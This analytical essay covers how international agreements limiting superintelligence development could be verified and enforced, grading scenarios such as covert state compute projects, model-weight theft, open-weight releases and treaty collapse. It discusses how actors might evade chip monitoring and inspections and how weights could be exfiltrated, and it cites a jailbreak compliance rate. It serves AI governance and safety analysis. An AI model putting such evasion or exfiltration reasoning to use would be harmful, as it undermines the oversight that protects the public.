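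Whistleblowers can expose a project of any size and may reveal what instruments miss, but only if somebody involved is willing to talk. The model treaty would void secrecy contracts that prevent such reports and offer asylum to informants and their families. Interviews are nearly as easy to arrange as these protections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff. Lie detectors would add little certainty because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. A suspicious result could still prompt a closer look.

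For known research organisations, Scher favours automated tools that scan code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Five or more employees from different departments could also declare regularly that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. This would cost little, but a skilled and determined violator could defeat it. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. These would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a breach, because nobody can yet reliably predict how capable a model will be after a given training run.

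### Finding out who is responsible

A hidden cluster may belong to one company, stand in another company's building and run a third party's code. Chip records can lead investigators to the last registered owner, but they do not show who gave the orders or whether the government knew. Hugging Face could not name its attackers when it disclosed the July break-in. OpenAI later came forward itself, but an actor deliberately breaking a limit would be very unlikely to do the same.

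Scher and colleagues reduce the problem by making several governments responsible at once. If a company in one country employs a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third, each of the three states must stop the part of the forbidden research under its jurisdiction. The other parties can then demand action from all three before establishing who led the project. They would still need a clearer idea of who led it before imposing sanctions or using force, because the company might have deceived its government.

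### Different measures for different actors

Governments can reach a leading developer before it starts training, because they know where it works and who runs it. Requiring a licence for large training runs would force the company to show its plans in advance, and the threat of losing the licence could deter it even if a fine would not. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and the company can pay no more than it owns. Governments could also require cloud providers to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips and to report unexpected training. Providers already offer customers tools for a similar task, detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining on rented computers.

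A small group without a licence can't be deterred by the threat of losing one, so the state has to rely on criminal law. The model treaty would require each member to have an agency that explains the rules to researchers and imposes penalties severe enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for prison sentences for unauthorised disclosures. They also suggest that members could consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

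Such an agency could keep in contact with most researchers at the leading AI companies, but not with everyone who has basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the first group numbers about 5,000, while the second may number tens of millions. The agency could also offer work, which AI researchers might need if a ban ended their profession. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge.

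Whoever holds a model's weights has to be responsible for protecting them from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to fix known weaknesses in their systems and guard against disloyal staff, although strict security also slows legitimate work. Confining a model to a closely monitored data centre would make it harder to steal and let inspectors see how its owner uses it. Confinement would do less to protect methods, which employees take with them when they change jobs.

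### States outside the agreement

A state that never signed has accepted neither inspections nor penalties, so the model treaty starts by restricting what such a state can buy. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or chipmaking machines. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chipmaking machines between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

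The treaty also gives outsiders reasons to sign. Members may own and make AI chips under supervision, and the coalition could also offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. A non-member could still rent monitored chips in member states remotely, but members could cut off access to those chips and even to finished models. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every country. That is plausible for a state that imports its chips and mainly wants reliable AI services. A state that already had enough chips for the training run it wanted would have less to lose from an embargo.

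If denial fails, the draft provides for sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Beyond these, it authorises "protective actions", which range from cyber operations and chip seizures to military strikes. A member may take such action against any state if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The member may not annex territory or try to replace the government.

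These conditions would be hard to enforce against the strongest members. A single member can act before the Council reviews its action. Since the Council decides unanimously, either superpower could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues cite precedents, including sanctions and strikes against Iran's nuclear programme, that show states will take such measures, but they acknowledge that the same measures may not work for AI.

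### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers already restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attacks in the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Its rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and expecting this should deter the state from trying.

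Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying and continues with covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or power plants. At the top are wider hostilities, in which states may threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the stand-off stable, the researchers want rivals to make this ladder clear to each other, place data centres far from cities and distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They also want chips kept away from extremist groups and rogue governments, which may not respond rationally to threats.

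The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody knows exactly when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage, so a rival may attack a harmless project or act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a project obeys the rules, though they call such inspectors speculative. They reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, yet their own scheme needs much of the same information to be stable. Spying can supply some of it, but the state under observation cannot tell whether its rival has understood what it saw.

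Covert sabotage can fail to deter, because the victim must know both that an attack took place and what provoked it. Hendrycks and colleagues value attacks that leave few signs, because these cause less diplomatic damage. But an attack that the victim mistakes for a technical fault delays one project without discouraging the next. Training runs also often fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government might blame its rival for such a failure.

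A state could also try to protect its project by building a giant data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the site during construction. This is a good argument against relying on a single protected site, but it would be less convincing if a state could train across many ordinary sites, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts will become easier.

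The most serious objection is that an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Placing the centres in remote areas would save lives in the first strike, and better cyberweapons might make a physical strike unnecessary. Neither measure determines how a government would react to losing a project it considered vital to its survival. Sabotage might still delay a dangerous system by months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the stand-off to give rivals time and reason to agree on inspections, not to last for decades.

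### Counter-geoengineering as a veto

Parker examines a milder counter-threat for geoengineering. A state that opposed cooling could release something that warms the planet by the same amount, which he calls countervailing, or try to remove the reflective particles from the stratosphere, which he calls neutralising. Neither method exists yet as a usable technology. Shooting down the aircraft that spread the particles would not count, because that is military action.

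For the threat to be credible, the countermeasure would have to cost little compared with the harm the opposing state expects from the cooling, and its side effects would have to be tolerable. It also should not stay in the air much longer than the particles it counters. Sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, would be unsuitable because it remains in the atmosphere for over 3,000 years. Whoever is considering the cooling must also know that the opposing state is ready to act.

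Parker illustrates the logic with a simple game in which state A wants to cool the planet and state B does not. In this version, each state's payoffs range from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| What happens | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A does not cool | 2 | 3 |
| A cools and B does nothing | 3 | 1 |
| A cools and B cancels the effect | 1 | 2 |

Suppose country A can cool the planet, but country B would rather cancel the cooling than accept it. A foresees this and does nothing, so B in effect has a veto it never needs to use. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has the same structure, except that A is considering a forbidden AI project and B would respond with sabotage. This deters A only if B would rather sabotage the project and risk retaliation or war than live with the finished model.

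The veto could lead to useful bargaining. B might drop its threat if A cut its emissions, much as a state might refrain from sabotage in return for inspections. But B could also use the threat to extort concessions, or to block cooling that almost every other country wanted. Unlike the states in the game, real governments do not know each other's preferences. B might be bluffing, and A might publicly commit to cooling before B can make its threat. If neither gave way, A could keep adding cooling particles while B added warming ones, at great risk to everyone else.

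Geoengineers would have time to negotiate, because a single flight has no measurable effect on the climate. Talks could continue for months or years while both programmes grew slowly. Opponents of an AI project have to act before training ends, so they have a stronger incentive to strike before they have established the facts.

### Three precedents from the Cold War

In 1963 a Soviet counter-threat failed to stop a US experiment in space. Under Project West Ford, the US Air Force planned to put a ring of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected, and a first launch in 1961 failed to release the needles. The Soviet Union then proposed giving other states a veto over such experiments, and threatened to destroy the ring from a second launch by sending needles round the Earth in the opposite direction. The United States apparently did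 not believe the threat and completed the experiment in May 1963. Later that year the two powers accepted a French compromise that required states to consult others but gave nobody a veto.

Horton and colleagues compare this dispute with two cases in which the superpowers agreed. In one, twelve countries met in Washington in 1959 to protect scientific research in Antarctica, where seven states claimed territory. The proposed treaty would set those claims aside. Argentina, Australia and Chile resisted until the Soviet Union quietly accepted the plan and the United States publicly pressed them. All three then signed, and the research continued.

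Both superpowers wanted to end atmospheric nuclear tests, and in 1963 they and Britain banned them by treaty. Nearly a hundred other countries had signed by the time the treaty took effect, but France and China had not, and they kept testing in the atmosphere. After protests and lawsuits by Australia and New Zealand, France announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground. China made the same change in 1980. The United States secretly helped France with underground testing and may have helped China too.

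Horton and colleagues rightly treat the three chosen cases as only preliminary support for their view that agreement between the superpowers would decide whether a large cooling programme goes ahead.

The test ban is the most useful precedent for AI, but also the least reassuring. It shows that pressure works better when the holdout receives an acceptable alternative. Detection also helped, because many countries could identify atmospheric tests by sampling the air. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty did not cover underground tests because they were hard to detect. But France held out for eleven years and China for seventeen, which would be long enough for a country outside an AI treaty to finish many training runs.

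### Privacy and the concentration of power

Strong enforcement would give the enforcers a great deal of information and authority. Scher warns that governments could use his mechanisms to suppress political opponents or legitimate research, and that careless inspectors could leak secrets. The danger varies greatly between methods. Software that records everything researchers do on their work computers intrudes on far more people than a channel for whistleblowers does.

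The RAND paper proposes limiting the damage by monitoring only very large uses of chips and by using tools that report a violation without revealing the underlying data. It also recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action, such as disabling chips. These safeguards suit a high limit, but a low one would affect far more people, and as training gets cheaper it might eventually have to cover ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring these computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, and they propose restricting AI research partly to avoid it. This would shift much of the intrusion from the wider public to researchers.

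They also argue that having no treaty would be more dangerous. A company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. If such a system is near, their reply is strong, because inspectors with limited powers are easier to restrain than the owners of a superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is decades away would see the surveillance as an immediate harm with an uncertain benefit.

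The reply also leaves out the power that the treaty gives to the United States and China. They would receive everything the technical body learns about every other member's data centres, and they could amend the treaty by agreement between themselves. Their amendments would bind all the other members, who may only make recommendations. A member that objected could leave, but only after giving up its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues allow for more states on the Council, which would meet part of this objection. If each new member also had a veto, however, the Council would find it harder to order an inspection before a violator finished its work.

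## Which scenarios are plausible, soon and later

A scenario's plausibility depends on whether the actor could do it, could continue despite opposition, and would want to, and on whether others would notice in time to stop it. A scenario is strong if all four factors already favour the actor, moderate if at least one is uncertain, and weak if at least one clearly goes against the actor and is unlikely to change within the period. These grades are judgements, and a scenario about breaking a treaty assumes that governments have first agreed on one.

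### A developer that uses its best model internally

Suppose a company has agreed with others to let an outside auditor check its most capable models before it relies on them. It then finishes a model that speeds up AI research and uses it to develop the next model before the auditor arrives. The company already has the model and the chips, so it could start the same day. Nobody could easily stop it, because the White House accord is voluntary and California's law requires only a quarterly summary of internal use, which the company writes itself.

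The temptation is strong, because a model that speeds up research is worth most while rivals have nothing like it. The pauses of 2026 show that companies sometimes hold back, but those pauses came after something had gone wrong. A developer can also break its promises unintentionally, as OpenAI did in July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. If the company can be that slow, a regulator who reads quarterly summaries has little chance of noticing in time. An employee might notice in time, and California protects whistleblowers.

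This scenario is very plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators into their companies, which would make it less plausible if the evaluators were free to publish their findings. Governments could also limit how far a company's internal models may be ahead of its public ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends this in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a post, also supports this limit, though it objects to much of the rest of the plan.

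### A superpower that exempts or withdraws its own programme

The easiest way for a superpower to exceed a limit is to keep its most important projects out of the agreement. Negotiators could exempt military and intelligence work, and both sides might welcome that. According to Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls on China, the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Other governments would know about the exemption, but not how large the exempted programme was or when it passed the limit.

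The United States and China cannot yet withdraw from a cap on training, because they have promised each other only talks and minimum guardrails. If they did agree on a cap by 2028, either could leave, and only the other could penalise it heavily for doing so. A government's power at home is less certain. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that American laboratories and data centres are private property, that Congress controls the money and that courts would hear the owners' claims. These obstacles would slow a government takeover of a data centre but would hardly affect an exemption that let a company carry on its usual work for a government customer.

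An exemption is therefore a strong scenario, and a withdrawal before 2029 is a moderate one. The grade for an exemption would change if inspectors had access to military computing sites, but Friedman considers the Chinese state poorly suited to disclosing honestly anything linked to its armed forces. The grade for a withdrawal depends mainly on whether a cap exists by 2029 and on how much the leaving state fears that its rival is ahead.

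### Open weights from a developer outside the arrangement

A developer that never joined the leaders' arrangement could publish the kind of model its members had agreed to hold back. Several Chinese companies have the technical capacity, since the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index. The developer's government would have to act before the release to stop it, and everyone else would notice only once the model was out.

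The lag also limits what the leaders can achieve alone. If they held back a new capability for a year and the followers still trailed by four months, the public would get an open version eight months before the leaders' own release. The followers might take longer without new American models to learn from, but a voluntary arrangement among leaders would still delay public access by months rather than years.

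Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. A company whose model is good enough to sell has a reason to keep it closed, so the developers closest behind the frontier may be the least willing to publish their weights. Those that do publish may take little care over safeguards. American government testers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for the American models they tested. The difference matters less than it seems to when weights are open, because users can remove good safeguards too.

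The scenario is quite plausible for a model several months behind the leaders, but much less plausible for the best model in the world, whose owner can charge for access. The first judgment would change if the developer's own country required approval before release. *AI 2040* proposes banning further advanced open-weights models, although the AI Futures Project has since said that its plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

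### Theft of a finished model

A foreign intelligence service is the most likely thief, because it has both the skills to steal a model and the data centres to run it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses separately the security of buildings, hardware suppliers, software suppliers, staff and stray emissions from equipment. A defender has to protect all of these because a thief needs a weakness in only one.

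The theft itself can be quick. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry the 2.8 terabytes of a model the size of Kimi K3 out of a building in a little over six hours. A slower connection would lengthen the theft, but to make the copying take ten years, the owner would have to limit all outgoing data to about 70 kilobits per second, or roughly 1,500 words of plain text per second. That is enough for a research site but far too little for a company with millions of customers. In the scenario in *AI 2040*, data centres have outgoing connections so slow that copying a model would take decades, and guards search everyone for storage devices.

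A state that stole a model could deny the theft and run the copy in secret. The owner would still have the original and might never notice. States have an obvious motive to steal models, though they can get some of the same benefit more safely by distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale. Nobody yet knows whether developers can make theft impractical. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) lists this among its open questions, and the plan depends on the United States and China eventually agreeing on the answer.

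Theft of a model's weights by a state is quite plausible, and only much tighter security at the leading companies would make it less so. Theft by a lone employee who hopes to exploit the model personally is not very plausible, because the employee would need chips or a trustworthy buyer. An employee who wanted to publish the weights would need neither chips nor a buyer, only a single copy.

### A small group that starts from nothing

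A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days takes about 145,000 H100s, and the largest single order that smugglers described to reporters was for 2,000 chips. A small group could not buy the remaining chips unnoticed. If it tried to rent them, the cloud provider would know that an unfamiliar customer wanted a cluster worth billions of dollars. The group would also need engineers who had trained large models, most of whom already have well-paid jobs.

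Some groups would want to try, but they lack the ability, could not keep the work secret, and could not withstand even one determined government. The scenario is therefore graded weak until at least 2028. A method that made training thousands of times cheaper would change the grade, but nothing in the recent record suggests one is that close. Until then, such a group could do far more with a model that someone else had published than by training its own.

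### The covert project in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project has modelled a secret state project under a treaty in unusual detail. Six people published its plan in July 2026, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, both known for the earlier forecast *AI 2027* (Axios' *First look* (2026)). The new scenario is a recommendation in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when an unrestrained race would have produced it in 2030.

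Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the text, describes the agreement. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. They then raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to work out how to build superintelligence safely. Developers must publish their methods, but not their weights.

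In one branch of the scenario, China cheats by keeping about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of the agreement. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the hidden chips are 0.25 per cent of the total, or 0.5 per cent of the half that the AI Futures Project assigns to AI research. That quantity is believable, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025. But the smuggled chips belong to many owners, so many people would know about an effort to collect them and could report it.

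| What the estimate covers | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that governments could trace | 98.5% | Astral Codex Ten |
| Compute that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, starting a year before the deal | 0.1–1.4% of the world total (80% range); median 1.5 million H100-equivalents | The scenario's supplement, as a reader quotes it |
| Effect of ten times less research compute | Progress about 6 times slower (80% range 3.5–8) | AI Futures Project |
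| Time for a project with the untraced 1.5% to gain a decisive advantage | More than a decade | Astral Codex Ten |
| Superintelligence in the branch with 500,000 chips | About 2044 | A reader's inference from the scenario |
| Chance that others find a project of that size | "Very likely", even without new technology | AI Futures Project |

The reader who worked out the date of 2044 was baffled that the secret project would need fourteen years, since superintelligence is only about a year away when the agreement takes full effect in 2030. The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress and the secret project has very little. The AI Futures Project's own rule of thumb would make the wait even longer. The hidden cluster is 200 times smaller than the one that would otherwise be doing research. If every tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, a 200-fold cut slows it about sixtyfold,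 or between 18 and 120 times across the stated range. The secret project presumably progresses faster than this because it can read everything the legal developers publish.

The result is sensitive to the number of chips. The branch gives China a third of the supplement's median estimate of what is possible. By the same rule of thumb, three times as many chips would more than double the speed and bring superintelligence forward to about 2036, before the treaty partners are ready. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports a wait of more than a decade even for a project six times the size of the one in the branch. These figures fit together poorly, so "a decade" is best read as a rough guess. The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that its uncertainty remains substantial. It also notes that the median does not yet allow for detection, and a larger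 project would be easier to find.

The project would have to stay hidden for all that time. One participant in the discussion of the scenario put the chance that spies would find it at more than 70 per cent. He also believed that most chips fail after about five years, in which case China would have to replace its hidden stock twice while foreign inspectors watched every chip factory. The AI Futures Project says that by 2040 each side would be very confident that no secret project existed, because they would have reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. But it puts the chance of such lie detectors in this scenario at about two thirds. Without them, each side would have to rely on the older methods, which the AI Futures Project is less sure about.

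Readers also disagreed about whether China would want to cheat. One argued that if both governments were frightened enough to sign such a treaty, neither would dare to build the AI it feared. Another replied that fear would only lead them to set a lower limit, and that each would still gain by going slightly above it. The second argument is stronger for slightly exceeding the limit than for a decade-long effort to build superintelligence, because the treaty exists to prevent a danger that superintelligence poses even to its makers. Even a successful project would need factories and robots to turn its AI into power. In *AI 2040* the world already has plenty of both, so a cheating government could take them over instead of openly building its own.

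A covert project by a superpower is moderately plausible. A superpower could probably hide enough chips to begin and could withstand considerable pressure after discovery, but on these estimates the project would probably be found before it finished. That would change if the project started once AI systems could already do most research, leaving it less to do, or if it had a much more efficient algorithm. One reader pointed out that if researchers found a way to run superintelligence on modest hardware, the United States and China would both know of it and could both use it in secret. Counting chips would then no longer reassure anyone. A covert project by a smaller state is not very plausible, since it could not collect half a million chips without a superpower's help.

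### Whether verification can keep a state in an agreement

Friedman's main criticism of *AI 2040* is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. States that share a fear of uncontrolled AI can still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with military links.

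Friedman sees the bargain as the obstacle. The plan attracts China by giving its companies published methods and time to catch up, but these concessions are the most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. Chinese leaders would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. They might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. Friedman also doubts the timetable. The plan needs declarations and new equipment for about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, while the AI Futures Project's own review finds that core parts of the verification work have not started or are behind schedule.

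Under the plan, each side could destroy the other's data centres. Some of these would be in third countries close to the rival, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project compares the effect to nuclear deterrence. Friedman responds that nuclear forces deter because they can survive a first strike, while a rival may be tempted to strike exposed data centres early in a crisis.

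The AI Futures Project has replied to a closely related objection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban. The critique doubts that any government would give a rival such power over its economy without a better procedure. It also doubts that China, perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, robots and electricity supply, would think it needed a treaty to rescue it.

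The AI Futures Project replies that it left the procedure loose on purpose and would accept a better one. It argues that even a loose arrangement is safer than the present race. It also argues that whichever side is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up.

That reply explains why one of the two would usually want an agreement. It does not show that both would want it at the same time, and the plan itself changes which of them is behind. Friedman's criticism therefore holds for the long run, but he underrates one effect of inspections. A government that is thinking of leaving because it suspects secret cheating may stay if inspectors can show that there is none, although inspections do not remove other motives for leaving.

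According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and their analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as advance notices, managed access to declared civilian clusters, shared tests for specific dangers and crisis hotlines. He wants limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, with outside arbitration and national laws that outlast a change of leader. The talks between Washington and Beijing in late 2026 are closer to his list than to Plan A.

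### A coalition of middle powers

*AI 2040* proposes that countries other than the United States and China would follow the rules without a real vote, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Astral Codex Ten adds that even this arrangement is a courtesy, because no other country can do much with AI. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have interests and leverage of their own, and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology.

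Both are right about different kinds of capacity. Ten states with 5,000 H100s each could train a model at roughly today's frontier in under a year, but their 50,000 chips would be 0.025 per cent of the world's supply in the scenario. A coalition that included the makers of lithography machines, processors and memory could do better because it could produce its own chips. It would still need chip designs, engineers and several years, and its preparations would be visible throughout.

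The motive already exists, since an American order in June 2026 cut allied countries off from Anthropic's best models. But the members most useful to a coalition depend on the United States for defence or on China for trade, and either superpower could try to draw one of them away with a private offer. A team in the geoengineering exercise at Banff suggested using such an offer on India.

A coalition is therefore unlikely to defy both superpowers openly. This becomes moderately plausible if one superpower supports the coalition, or if the two stop cooperating and neither can risk punishing the other's allies. A coalition is more likely to build a modest joint programme and offer to stop it in return for a vote.

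### Small groups after years of cheaper training

Even if nobody cheats, the agreement weakens as training gets cheaper. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement can work between parties that distrust each other, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. The AI Futures Project wants to finish before then, and has in mind a few decades at most.

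It could happen sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, what takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²² in just under ten years. Sixteen H100s could do that in about 18 days. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would reach that level in under five years. But these rates assume that research continues at its present pace. If a ban cut research effort to a tenth of its present level, the ten-year wait would grow to between thirty years and a century, depending on how strongly effort affects progress.

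*AI 2040* relies on regulators to slow research into algorithms, and on compulsory publication to make that research less profitable, since rivals could copy every advance. One reader thought this was far too weak. He expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods. The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but said it would consider them if there were the political will. Another reader thought the danger was remote because about 90 per cent of past progress in algorithms depended on large-scale computing. That figure is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found, but it comes from years when nobody capped compute.

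A small group building a model as good as the best of 2026 is a moderate scenario by the late 2030s. The group could not withstand a police raid but might never face one, because inspectors have no reliable way to find a cluster that small. Some groups will certainly want to try. The grade depends mostly on whether efficiency research continues, legally or otherwise. A small group leading the world in the 2030s remains a weak scenario, unless everyone else has stopped and the group is one breakthrough away from passing them.

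### When an agreement collapses

Agreements often end for reasons that have little to do with their subject. Astral Codex Ten notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, until tension over Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023. It expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A treaty on AI could likewise fail over Taiwan or a trade war, even if inspectors were reporting full compliance.

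The danger after an agreement ends depends on what it allowed while it was in force. In *AI 2040*, governments keep building data centres and restrain AI mainly by regulating how the owners use them. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because owners could quickly switch them to forbidden research if the rules lapsed. In theory, 200 million H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under two hours. Compulsory publication would also have made the same methods known to everyone. One reader feared that the number of companies that might build superintelligence would rise from one or two to dozens.

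Another reader proposed destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that make them. He estimated that rebuilding the industry would take ten to twenty years, during which governments could negotiate a new agreement. The AI Futures Project conceded that this might be as good as its own plan or better, but argued that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips, which gives a state little advantage while there are many legal clusters, might be the most powerful AI project on Earth if the world gave up advanced computing.

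Negotiators cannot fully avoid this trade-off. A cheat with 500,000 hidden chips is far behind if there are 200 million legal ones, but if the agreement collapses, that huge legal stock is ready for a race. Reducing the legal stock to 5 million makes a collapse much less dangerous, but the cheat then has one chip for every ten legal ones. The better choice depends on whether secret cheating or open collapse is more likely. The estimates above support the smaller stock, because the AI Futures Project considers a hidden project very likely to be found but gives its own agreement only about even odds of surviving a decade intact.

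If the agreement collapsed, many actors could race, no treaty would restrain them, and each would have reason to fear the others. Everyone would notice, but nobody would have an agreed way to respond. This scenario is quite plausible under an agreement like the one in *AI 2040*. It would be less plausible with a smaller stock of chips, long notice periods for withdrawal, or a separate promise to keep inspectors in place if the rest of the agreement failed.

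### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Able to do it? | Able to withstand opposition? | Willing? | Would others stop it in time? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To about 2028** | | | | | |
| Developer exceeds its promises internally | Yes | Yes, the promises are voluntary | Often | Probably not | Strong |
| Superpower exempts its own programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Superpower withdraws from a cap | Yes | Largely | If it fears its rival | Only the other superpower might | Moderate |
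| Follower publishes open weights | Yes, some months behind | Needed only until release | Some are | Rarely | Strong |
| State steals a finished model | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Strong |
| Small group trains a frontier model from scratch | No | No | Some are | Yes | Weak |
| **In the 2030s** | | | | | |
| Superpower runs a covert project | Yes, but slowly | Largely | Uncertain | Probably | Moderate |
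| Middle powers defy both superpowers | In part | No | To escape dependence | Yes | Weak |
| Small group matches the models of 2026 | If research continues | No, but it may stay hidden | Some are | Often not | Moderate |
| Many actors race after a collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes, out of fear | No | Strong |

Several widely feared scenarios are not very plausible. A billionaire or terrorist group trying to build the world's most powerful AI in secret would lack the chips and engineers, much as Greenfinger, the hypothetical lone geoengineer, would lack the aircraft. Sanctions might not deter a small outlaw state, but it could not acquire the hardware for a frontier training run and would do better to steal or download a model. A secret project would need more than a few months to overtake the rest of the world, unless it began when the leaders were already close to the capability it sought.

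In three of the most plausible scenarios, companies or governments act within the law or close to it. A fourth begins after the law has lapsed. Only theft fits the usual picture of a rogue actor, and the most likely thief is an intelligence service.
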